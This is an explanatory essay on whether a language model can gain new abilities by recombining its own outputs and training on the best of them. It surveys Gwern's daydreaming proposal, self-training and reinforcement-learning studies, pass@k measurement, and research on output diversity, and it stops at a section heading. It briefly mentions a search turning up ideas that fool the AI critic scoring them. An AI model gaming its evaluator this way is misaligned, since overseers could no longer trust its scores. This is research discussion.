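# Can a language model gain capabilities by recombining its own outputs and training on the best of them?

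## The claim and the loop it describes

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the program over an enormous body of writing and gradually adjusting them so that the program gives a higher probability to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw involves chance, the same prompt can yield a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn.

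After this first training, the weights normally stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes them again by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. People may write these examples, or a model or automated pipeline may produce them, and examples produced this second way are called synthetic data. Training a model on its own outputs is called self-training. In plain self-training, the model answers many questions, a filter may remove the bad answers, and the model trains on the remaining answers unchanged.

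Recombination adds a step before the training, in which a person or program makes a new example out of two or more existing outputs, concepts, skills or partial solutions. The claim is that several rounds of prompting a model to combine things in unusual ways, selecting the better results and training the model on them will give it abilities it lacked, beyond those that plain self-training on the same budget would give it. The claim fails if the model only becomes more reliable at what it could already do, if plain self-training does as well, or if the new ability came from outside the loop.

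### Sharpening, extension and outside help

To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need a measure that accounts for chance. They usually use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves an equation in 5% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of about 92%.

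Suppose training raises this model's success rate on the equation from 5% to 80%. This is sharpening, because the model now more often gives an answer it could already produce in a modest number of tries. The improvement is large for a user who asks once. But a user able to recognise the right answer would very probably have found it among 50 answers from the old model.

Extension is a gain in which the new model solves problems that the old model failed to solve in a stated, large number of tries. For example, the old model fails a geometry problem in all of 10,000 attempts, and the new one solves it in 30 out of 100. The definition includes the number of tries because a language model gives almost any string of tokens a nonzero probability, so it is rarely true that the old model could never have written a given solution. Even after 10,000 straight failures, its success rate could be as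 high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

Now suppose a larger model writes solutions to a thousand similar geometry problems, and the smaller model trains on them and then solves the problem it had failed to solve before. This is extension by the definition just given, but it is not evidence for the loop, because the smaller model may have copied an ability the larger one already had. The larger model is a stronger teacher, meaning a more capable model that supplies examples or judgments. Much the same is true if it only grades the smaller model's outputs, since its choice of which to keep carries information the smaller model lacked. Gains from a stronger teacher have to be counted separately, as do gains from a person who splits the problems into parts, or from documents and answer keys that the model did not produce.

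### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The clearest published version of the idea is *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It takes up the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no language model has made a major discovery despite having read so much. Gwern suggests that models lack two abilities. A deployed model does not learn from its own work, which he compares to amnesia. It also computes only when someone gives it a task, whereas people keep thinking in the background. He connects this background thinking with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become active when a person isn't concentrating on anything in particular.

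His remedy is a loop that runs without a task. A program draws two items at random from a store, such as a database of text passages. A first prompt asks the model for a deep and non-obvious connection between them and suggests some leads, such as whether the two are abstractly analogous or what tension exists between them. A second prompt asks the model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that pass go back into the store or into training data, and can turn up in a later draw.

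That "or" matters because the claim is about the model's weights, and only training on the note changes them. Storing the note changes only what the model may read before it answers, and deleting it leaves the model as it was before. Gwern allows for either, and doesn't specify how high a score should have to be or how the training would run. He mentions a variant in which the model trains on both good and bad results, each labelled, so that a user can later ask for the good kind.

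Gwern's first reason to expect the loop to work is that judging is easier than generating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. His second is that each success adds to the number of possible combinations. A store of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and one new item adds another 1,000. He thinks pairs are enough, because a useful combination of three things can usually arise in two steps, as long as at least one of the pairs inside it was interesting enough to save. He also cites a growth model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombination keeps yielding innovations.

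Counting the possible pairs gives the number of candidates, but not the share of them that are any good. Gwern expects almost all of them to be useless. He also worries that the search will turn up ideas that fool the critic, and asks whether an outside authority would have to review results before the system saves them. If so, part of the gain would come from that authority.

The loop is expensive because its yield is low. Gwern calls this overhead the daydreaming tax and puts its rough ceiling at 20 to 1, a figure he bases on the human example without deriving it. In the same passage he allows that a good solution might cost 100 times as much as the model alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so it seems safest to read them as a guess that the overhead is large. He expects that companies would accept it to make proprietary training data for small, cheap models. But a small model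 trained on a large model's daydreams has a stronger teacher, so even great commercial success would not support the claim that a model can gain capabilities from its own outputs.

The essay is a proposal. Gwern ran no experiment, and he presents the loop as an illustration of what an answer might look like.

His starting premise is also out of date. The software engineer Sean Goedecke once made a similar observation, that language models had yet to produce interesting mathematics, and he considered this the strongest evidence of a real gap because mathematics needs no laboratory. Neither statement was still true by late 2026, when models had produced research mathematics, some of it with proofs that a computer can check line by line. This makes the puzzle much weaker, at least in mathematics, but it settles little about the loop. A model's discovery isn't evidence that it gained the ability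 by recombining its outputs and retraining on them, and the loop might still add something to a model that already makes discoveries.

### Precursors

Gwern names wake-sleep learning as a loose inspiration. A wake-sleep system has a generative model, which produces data, and a recognition network, which infers what would have produced given data. The system interprets real data while "awake", then trains the recognition network on data generated by the generative model while "asleep".

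*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) applied this scheme to a system that solves problems by writing short programs. After each waking phase, the system looks for fragments that its successful programs share and adds them to a library as new building blocks. It then assembles random programs from the library, treats what they do as new problems, solves those, and trains its search network on an equal mix of these "fantasies" and replays of real tasks. In one run it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted whole lists. The sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library and 32 in the original vocabulary, where Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, the system improved from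 solving 3.7% to 79.6%.

This is a very clear case of extension. It shows why the definition needs a budget, because the starting language could already express the sorting program but no feasible search would have found it. But the conditions were favourable. People supplied the training tasks, and selection was exact because on tasks such as list sorting, a program either reproduces the given examples or does not. DreamCoder is also not a language model, and its library is a separate structure that can grow, unlike an ordinary model's weights.

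Iterated amplification combines a model's outputs in a fixed way. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) had an expert break a question into easier subquestions, had copies of the current model answer those, and combined the answers into an answer to the whole question. They then trained the model to give the combined answer directly, which made it better at helping with the next, harder question. The model began by answering at random and learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding distances in a network of 64 points, almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. But the "expert" was an algorithm written by hand to break down each task, so for the present claim the decomposition counts as outside help. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real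 problems.

### Attempts to build it

Several people have built something like the daydreaming loop, mostly without changing any weights. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke describes a prototype that runs on prompts and a file of facts. When he simply asked a model to connect two ideas, the results were vague, such as touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium". Filling the prompt with poetry and stray facts made no visible difference. He could not get a model to supply random facts reliably, so he requested them twenty at a time, one discipline after another, and pasted them together. When he restricted the ideas to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem in a field he knew well, it produced a few ideas that struck him as new and promising. This is one person's impression, and a human expert rather than the model judged the ideas.

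An anonymous site, *Daydream // Residue*, publishes the output of a scheduled loop based on Gwern's specification. The loop draws on a curated collection that includes its own earlier writing and keeps what passes evaluation; most runs yield nothing. *ReMIND* (2026) pairs concepts such as the periodic table and tarot, and gives the same prompts to a low-temperature "wake" module and a high-temperature "dream" module, which differ only in their sampling.

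A more controlled study, *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026), suggests some caution about what such loops deliver. It let models continue a text with no task and inserted a sentence on a new subject every few hundred tokens. An AI judge rated the interrupted text 1.2 to 1.4 points higher for surprise on a ten-point scale, but placing a judge inside the loop added nothing. On a packing problem where a program could check the answers, the interruptions produced three to four times as many valid, distinct candidate methods, but the best candidate was no better than before. The study involved no training, so it does not show what a model might have learned from the extra variety.

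Two research groups did change the weights. In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture that included material meant to bridge different domains, and compared them with models fine-tuned without it. On one model with 8 billion parameters, the bridging material added 5.64 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 1.74 when the pairings were random. This contrast is the most direct evidence here that the content of a combination matters, but it is fragile. The gain appeared only when the fine-tuning could adjust enough weights. It did not appear in two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and in another small model, Mistral-7B, the bridging material reduced accuracy in all nine runs. According to the paper, about 2.2 of the 5.64 points came from fewer answers getting stuck in repetition.

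Zahn and colleagues also report a gain of 14.5 points on grade-school mathematics, scored by exact answers. But the setting that produced this gain had lower absolute accuracy than one with fewer adjustable weights, so some of the gain may come from avoiding damage to the model rather than improving it. They also describe the training text inconsistently, in one place as examples derived from chat conversations and in another as bridging material from research papers. If it came from research papers, the model had outside help. We also can't determine from a difference in accuracy whether training extended the model's capabilities or sharpened existing ones.

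They also built a second system that stores connections between scientific findings as notes instead of changing the model's weights. They withdrew that system's headline accuracy figure because the AI judge had found connections nearly 100% of the time under every condition, even between findings from a single field. If the critic in Gwern's loop passed everything, the loop would accumulate outputs without selecting the best ones.

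In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) wanted models to absorb new facts. Their model reads a passage and writes several "dreams" about it, with a randomly chosen part of the network also active to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the dreams that seem most likely to change the model usefully, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. It rewards a dream if the copy trained on it then does better on a downstream test. After training on 200 passages, the full system correctly answered 46.2% of questions about them without seeing the text, compared with 31.9% for the model before training. The score was 36.2% without the dreaming stage and 44.7% with only the random mixing removed.

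The facts and the test came from outside the model, so the experiment did not test whether a model can improve by recombination alone. The whole dreaming stage added ten points. Random mixing, the part closest to recombination, added 1.5 points, a difference that Behrouz and colleagues report without a margin of error. Most of the benefit came from generating text about the passages, choosing among the results and training on them, which a model can do without combining anything.

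## What a model gains from training on its own plain outputs

Recombination has to outperform plain self-training, which accounted for most of the benefit in the experiment by Behrouz and colleagues. How well a model performs after plain self-training depends on what the developers check, how they sample and which model they start from.

### Keeping the correct answers

The best-known recipe uses problems with known answers, so the filter can be a program that compares each final answer with a key. Researchers fine-tune the model on its correct solutions, then have the updated model try the problems again to produce examples for the next round. Two early systems that work this way are STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) and ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2024). *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) groups them together because both use a correctness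 filter or other external feedback to turn a model's outputs into training data.

Suppose the model gets 20 attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, about two solutions pass the filter, and training on them makes similar solutions more likely. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all 20 will almost certainly fail, and the problem contributes nothing to the training set. The model might still solve it later, because methods practised on easier problems may carry over. Most of the argument about self-training is over how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

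The answer key provides a small amount of outside help, since it only marks each attempt right or wrong. It is an imperfect filter because solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning also pass.

### The sharpening account

Some methods use no answer key and let the model judge its own answers. A model can't create information about the world by rereading its own outputs, so it isn't obvious why this should work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the gain is computational, because a model may contain a good answer that is hard to extract.

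Their simplest example of such an answer is the full response to which the model assigns the highest probability. Generating one token at a time can miss it. For example, the most likely first word might have a probability of 60% but lead to ten equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 6%. Another first word might have a probability of 40% and lead to one continuation 90% of the time, so that full response has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely next word would miss this response. Searching for the most probable response is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of an existing response is easy. The model can therefore sample 50 responses and train on the one to which it assigns the highest probability, after which it produces in one attempt what previously took 50.

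Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, but they define the word more narrowly than it is used here. In their definition, a sharpened model puts most of its probability on the responses that the original model scored highest. Let y\*(x) be the original model's most probable response to prompt x, and let π(y\*(x) | x) be its probability. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the average of 1/π(y\*(x) | x) over prompts. The term for a prompt is 50 if the model gives its most probable response once in 50 attempts, and a million if it does so once in a million. A method that deliberately explores unusual responses can need fewer samples when the models under consideration have a suitable mathematical structure. But it still aims at the response that the original model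 rates highest, so if that response is wrong, perfect sharpening makes the model give it reliably.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, this training improved accuracy by amounts that varied with the model and task. Fine-tuning the small model Phi3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 responses gave it a relative gain of 19% on competition mathematics over the original model choosing the most likely word at each step. The relative gain was 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points either way. These are favourable cases, because they picked combinations of model and task where choosing the likeliest response already worked well, and they reported the best point in each training run.

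In an invented example of sharpening, a model takes a test of 100 problems. It has a one-in-four chance of solving each of 80 problems per attempt and no chance of solving the other 20. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@256 is 80% because it will almost certainly solve each of those 80 at least once in 256 attempts. Training raises its chance on each of the 80 to three in four. Pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@256 stays at 80% because the model still can't solve the other 20.

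Pass@256 can also fall while pass@1 rises. A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%. If training makes the model use another approach more often and the rate drops to 0.1%, pass@256 drops to 23%. Large gains on easier problems can outweigh a few losses like this in the average pass@1 for the whole test.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes further

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards closely resembles filtered self-training, and developers have used it to build many of the models that reason at length before answering. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version of the method, the training step subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly. If two of eight answers are correct,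 each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model therefore learns from wrong answers too, as long as the group contains at least one correct answer.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. Many researchers had expected the training to teach models new ways of reasoning, as it had for programs that play Go. The paper tested language models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and also covered problems with images. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128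 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

The original model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 competition problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were among those the original was likely to give. They checked this on only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems.

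Lucky guesses could distort this comparison. Given enough attempts, a model may reach a correct number through bad reasoning, and the original model would benefit more because its answers vary more. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had managed to solve. The original had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Loss of variety explains only part of the gap, since raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs varied as much as the original's helped a little but did not close it.

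By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. A test of whether a model can gain capabilities by recombining its own outputs has to rule out gains that come from a stronger teacher.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) replied in June 2026, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that the limit comes from the training step itself. When all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. Problems just beyond the model's reach are the most likely to produce such groups. They therefore sample each training problem 256 times, pick ten that the model rarely solves and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20 before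 resuming reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

So the reply largely agrees with Yue and colleagues about ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gain it reports depends on a teacher. It suggests that very little help may produce a large gain. But each comparison had only three models (the original, one with ordinary training and one with the full method), so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the worked solutions from that of the choice of problems.

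The −0.5 also averages results that point in opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the method with a teacher did. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut pass@256 on a set of 500 competition problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. The Qwen3 result looks like extension without a teacher, but training could instead have taught the model to finish its answers in the expected form. The original Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME problems at the first attempt, and neither did a second model, already trained to reason at length, on AIME 2024. Scores that low may mean that something in the set-up, such as a length limit or a required answer format, was hiding what the models could do.

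Cai and colleagues mention two more optimistic studies. ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues (2025) find an improvement when the scoring takes account of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result. The safest reading is that short runs of ordinary reinforcement learning mostly sharpen abilities the model already has, though this may not hold for every model or length of training.

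An experiment with spurious rewards also suggests that much of the gain came from abilities the model already had. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the proper reward with one that, depending on the run, rewarded answers at random, rewarded wrong answers, or rewarded only the correct format. Qwen2.5-Math still made large gains, while LLaMA and OLMo models did not. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the Qwen gains can't have come from it. A higher score on a Qwen model alone is therefore weak evidence that a new training loop's filter contributed to the gain.

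### Training on unchecked code

Zhang and colleagues at Apple removed the correctness filter. They took about 10,000 programming problems from an outside source, had a model write one solution to each, discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the same model on the rest without running any of the code. On LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of programming problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% with one attempt per problem. Five other models, from the Qwen, LLaMA and GPT-OSS families, gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

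Their explanation starts with the sampling temperature T, which replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 2, a token that was 81 times as likely as another becomes only 9 times as likely. The same temperature applies throughout the text, but programs contain two kinds of position that need opposite treatment. At a "lock", such as the value after an equals sign in a condition, one token is right and any other breaks the program. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several approaches could work and variety helps. A low temperature makes errors at locks less likely but reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse.

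Zhang and colleagues sampled the training solutions at altered temperatures and, in the main experiments, limited sampling to the most likely tokens. At a lock, this cut-off leaves one or a few candidates, and training moves nearly all the probability onto them. At a fork, several candidates remain, and training makes their probabilities more even. The new model can then run at a higher temperature without picking wrong tokens at locks. Adjusting the original model's temperature did not reproduce the effect. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature they tried.

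The cut-off also acts as a filter, since it uses the model's own probabilities to exclude single tokens. But the method helped even without it. In a stress test, the team sampled at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many others turned into a jumble of languages halfway through. The model trained on these outputs still improved to 48.1%, although it needed a cut-off when answering the test questions.

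The stress test matters for recombination because creative prompting often relies on high temperatures and odd outputs. A model trained on strange combinations might improve for the same reason as the model trained on gibberish, regardless of the combinations' content. An experiment therefore needs a comparison model trained on uncombined outputs sampled in the same way. Without one, researchers could mistake an effect of the sampling for an effect of the combinations.

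These gains may not go beyond sharpening. On the hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the training did more than make the model repeat its most likely answer. But five attempts are too few to show that training extended what the model can solve. A problem that a model solves 2% of the time has a pass@5 below 10% and a pass@256 above 99%, and problems like that could account for the whole rise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the original model already had ability that ordinary sampling did not bring out.

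### Training on text written without a task

Programming problems still guide what a model writes. Two studies from 2026 removed nearly all of this guidance and let models generate text freely, with opposite results.

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training text is public. In each round, a model wrote a billion tokens and then trained further on them. With no prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 59.5, 58.9 and 58.6 in three rounds. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens from the original training data did not prevent the decline. The drops are small and the tables give no margins of error, but both models ended lower than they began in all three setups.

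Filtering the text by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did not produce a gain. The smaller model wrote three times as much text as training required, and the researchers tried keeping only the third with low, middle or high perplexity. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 before training. Keeping the low or middle third may have prevented some damage, though differences this small could be noise.

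To test whether the training settings had caused the decline, Nakamura and colleagues used the same settings to train the models on a billion tokens from the curated collection that OLMo's developers had used for the second stage of training. The smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so the settings alone were not the cause. When they instead used a billion tokens from the first-stage collection, on which the models had already trained, the larger model slipped to 65.1 and the smaller one apparently rose to 66.3. That last figure looks wrong, and the paper does not explain the jump.

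To look for a cause in the text itself, they converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the texts were on average. The self-written texts generally became more alike from round to round, but similarity did not track the benchmark scores. For example, with 64-token openings, the smaller model's third-round text was the least varied of all, yet its score of 59.0 was the best third-round result for that model. Text quality seemed a more likely cause. When GPT-4o compared samples as potential training data, it chose the original text over the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of pairs in the first round and 98% in the third.

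This is mild evidence against the idea that plain self-training fails because it lacks the variety that creative prompting would supply. The evidence is limited because average similarity can stay almost the same while rare topics disappear. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement has succeeded elsewhere because of pipelines in which people "inject external intelligence". Their experiment is consistent with that, but they did not test any such pipeline.

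Alemohammad and colleagues also sampled text with no prompt. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on five million tokens of its own text improved its scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and the same amount of ordinary public text did not produce these improvements. The reasoning gains lasted through the training. With text sampled at the highest temperature, the score on grade-school mathematics rose sharply early on, then fell back towards where it started. Under the same procedure, LLaMA-3.2-1B gained nothing in mathematics, got worse at code, and improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, where training on ordinary text often helped as much.

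They explain this as "latent capability resurfacing". On this view, a model acquires abilities in its first training that its usual answers do not fully show, and a weak training signal from suitable text can bring them out. Which text is suitable depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but had a different training recipe, helped less, and text from LLaMA helped least and often did harm. This ranking suggests that the benefit did not come from knowledge in the text, because the most capable model's text should then have helped most.

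The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. Samples that resembled the mathematics test helped no more than samples that did not. Qwen's text and LLaMA's text could have opposite effects even when they were almost equally predictable to the Qwen model. Memorisation does not explain the gains either. In a separate experiment with Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training data is public, the researchers could extract only 34 training passages word for word, down from about 540, while the model's score on a science test rose by about 2.5 points.

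They did not sample the original Qwen model hundreds of times on the problems it solved only after training, which would have directly tested whether the ability was already there. The idea that training resurfaced an existing ability is therefore a reasonable inference from which texts help which models.

The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison:

| | Nakamura and colleagues | Alemohammad and colleagues |
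|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B |
| Self-written text | 1 billion tokens a round, for three rounds | 5 million tokens, read 40 times |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 and 0.00009 | 0.000001 |
| Tests | Knowledge, comprehension and common sense | Similar tests, plus mathematics and code |

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, differs here by a factor of at least 60, and this probably matters. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B at a rate of 0.00001, it improved, but at a tenth of that rate it hardly changed. The smaller Pythia-1B improved modestly at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it improved briefly and then got worse, so the suitable rate depends on the model. Nakamura and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model at six times the rate that suited Pythia-6.9B.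 The curated text did no harm at that rate, but a model's own text might, because it contains errors.

The amount of training differs less than the table suggests, because 40 passes over five million tokens come to 200 million, a fifth of one OLMo round. The choice of tests probably explains part of the contrast, since Qwen made some of its clearest gains in mathematics and code, which the OLMo study did not measure. But on the two tests of reasoning and common sense that both studies used, Qwen improved while the OLMo models did slightly worse in the first round of training on unprompted text.

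The remaining explanation is the model family. OLMo and LLaMA were among the models that failed to benefit from spurious rewards in the work of Shao and colleagues, so OLMo may simply have less latent ability of this kind. Training OLMo-2 on five million tokens at the low rate, and Qwen on a billion at the high one, would help separate the effect of the family from that of the settings, but neither group ran that experiment.

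## Creative prompting and the variety it produces

Self-training can only use what the model writes, and a plain prompt tends to produce the model's usual answers. Creative prompting aims to produce unusual ones without changing the model's weights. For instance, a prompt might pair random concepts or ask for several dissimilar answers.

For any prompt, a model's weights determine the probability of every possible answer. Adding words to the prompt changes these probabilities, so an answer that is rare by default may become common. A model asked how to cool a building may seldom propose copying a termite mound, but it probably will if the prompt mentions termites.

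Adding concepts to a prompt only helps if they are the right ones. Suppose an idea has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt under the plain prompt, and a one-in-a-thousand chance when the prompt also contains the right pair of concepts. If a program picks pairs at random and hits the right one once in 10,000 attempts, random pairing produces the idea once in ten million attempts (1/10,000 × 1/1,000), a tenth as often as the plain prompt. To break even, the right pairs would have to make up one in a thousand of all pairs, or about 500 of the 499,500 in Gwern's store of 1,000 items. Random pairing therefore needs either a huge number of attempts or some guidance about which pairs are promising, and guidance from a person would be outside help.

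The same numbers complicate the definition of extension. In 10,000 attempts, the model has about a 1% chance of producing the idea with the plain prompt and is nearly certain to produce it with the right pair. If training later makes the idea common with the plain prompt, the change looks like extension or sharpening depending on which prompts the old model was given. For a fair comparison, the old model should be tested with the creative prompts too.

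### How alike the default answers are

To measure variety in short answers, such as names, researchers can count the distinct ones or calculate coverage, the share of a known list of valid answers that the model produced. For longer texts, they average the similarity in meaning over all pairs, much as Nakamura and colleagues did, where a score of 1 means identical meaning. None of these methods measures the quality of the answers.

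Default answers are very alike by the similarity measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs answered different requests, so their scores show the scale of the measure rather than how varied answers to the same request could have been.

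Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 responses formed two visible clusters. Responses in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

A model's choice of concepts to combine also lacks variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Each model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common in all three model families. A loop that lets the model pick its own random concepts may therefore keep drawing the same ones. Goedecke had similar trouble getting random facts from a model.

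Some of this uniformity comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people who rate answers during this stage, who they think prefer familiar text. In their account, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under the model before post-training, and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Raters might instead have been rewarding something that tends to accompany predictable text, such as clarity.

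Developers usually train the model to maximise this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Among equally useful answers, the optimal model gives each one a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. If γ is 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely, the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of one half.

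The bias cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tracked the variety of a 70-billion-parameter model's poems through its training, measuring variety as one minus the poems' average similarity. Variety fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, before training on preferences had begun, and then to 10.8%. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and only the preference stage reduced it. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

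### Temperature, personas and random words

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get rarer outputs, but in a story-writing test, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn et al., 2024) found that temperature correlated only weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence. *LLM Discussion* (2024) reports that higher temperatures made suggested uses for everyday objects more varied without raising their creativity scores, and that the output became nonsense at 1.6 and above. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), a measure combining originality with quality rose with temperature and then fell, peaking at different temperatures for different kinds of writing.

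Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with a rule called min-p, which prevents nonsense by discarding tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61.2% of cases.

A prompt can assign the model a persona, such as a nurse or a retired engineer, to get it to draw on different material. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 830 fitness-product ideas written with personas to 830 written without. Personas raised one of the paper's two counts of variety from 85 to 190, but the other only from 23 to 27. More elaborate personas may add little. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that fine detail in the persona descriptions did not noticeably increase the variety of wording.

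*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with people, using ideas for student products costing under $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top tenth by customers' willingness to buy, but they were also more alike. Several remedies brought variety close to the human level, including random personas, random design constraints, asking the model to reason step by step, and pooling ideas from different companies' models. Pooling can help because answers from different models, though similar, are less alike than answers from a single model.

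The range of ideas also kept widening, without levelling off, as their number grew from 100 to 1,000, although some kinds of ideas that people had explored remained hard to reach. Another successful method had the model propose solutions to needs that people had identified, so some of the variety came from outside the model.

Prompting with random concepts is closer to Gwern's proposal. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put a random word in front of questions such as "Name 10 Olympic sports" and asked each question 100 times. For Gemma3 4B, a small model, the word raised the median number of distinct answers from 18 to 35, out of about 1,000 answers. The median rose less for larger models, from 21 to 26 for Mistral Large and from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using up to ten words instead of one made no reliable difference.

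The word's meaning may not matter. Agrawal and Goyal report that strings of random letters worked just as well, although their averages for strings and words are identical in every entry, which could be a copying error. If the result holds, the extra text disturbs the model's usual choice, and the model isn't combining two ideas. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) deliberately uses this kind of disturbance by instructing the model to write a random string and then use it to guide its answer. An experiment on recombination therefore also needs a comparison in which meaningless text replaces the second concept.

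### Asking for several answers

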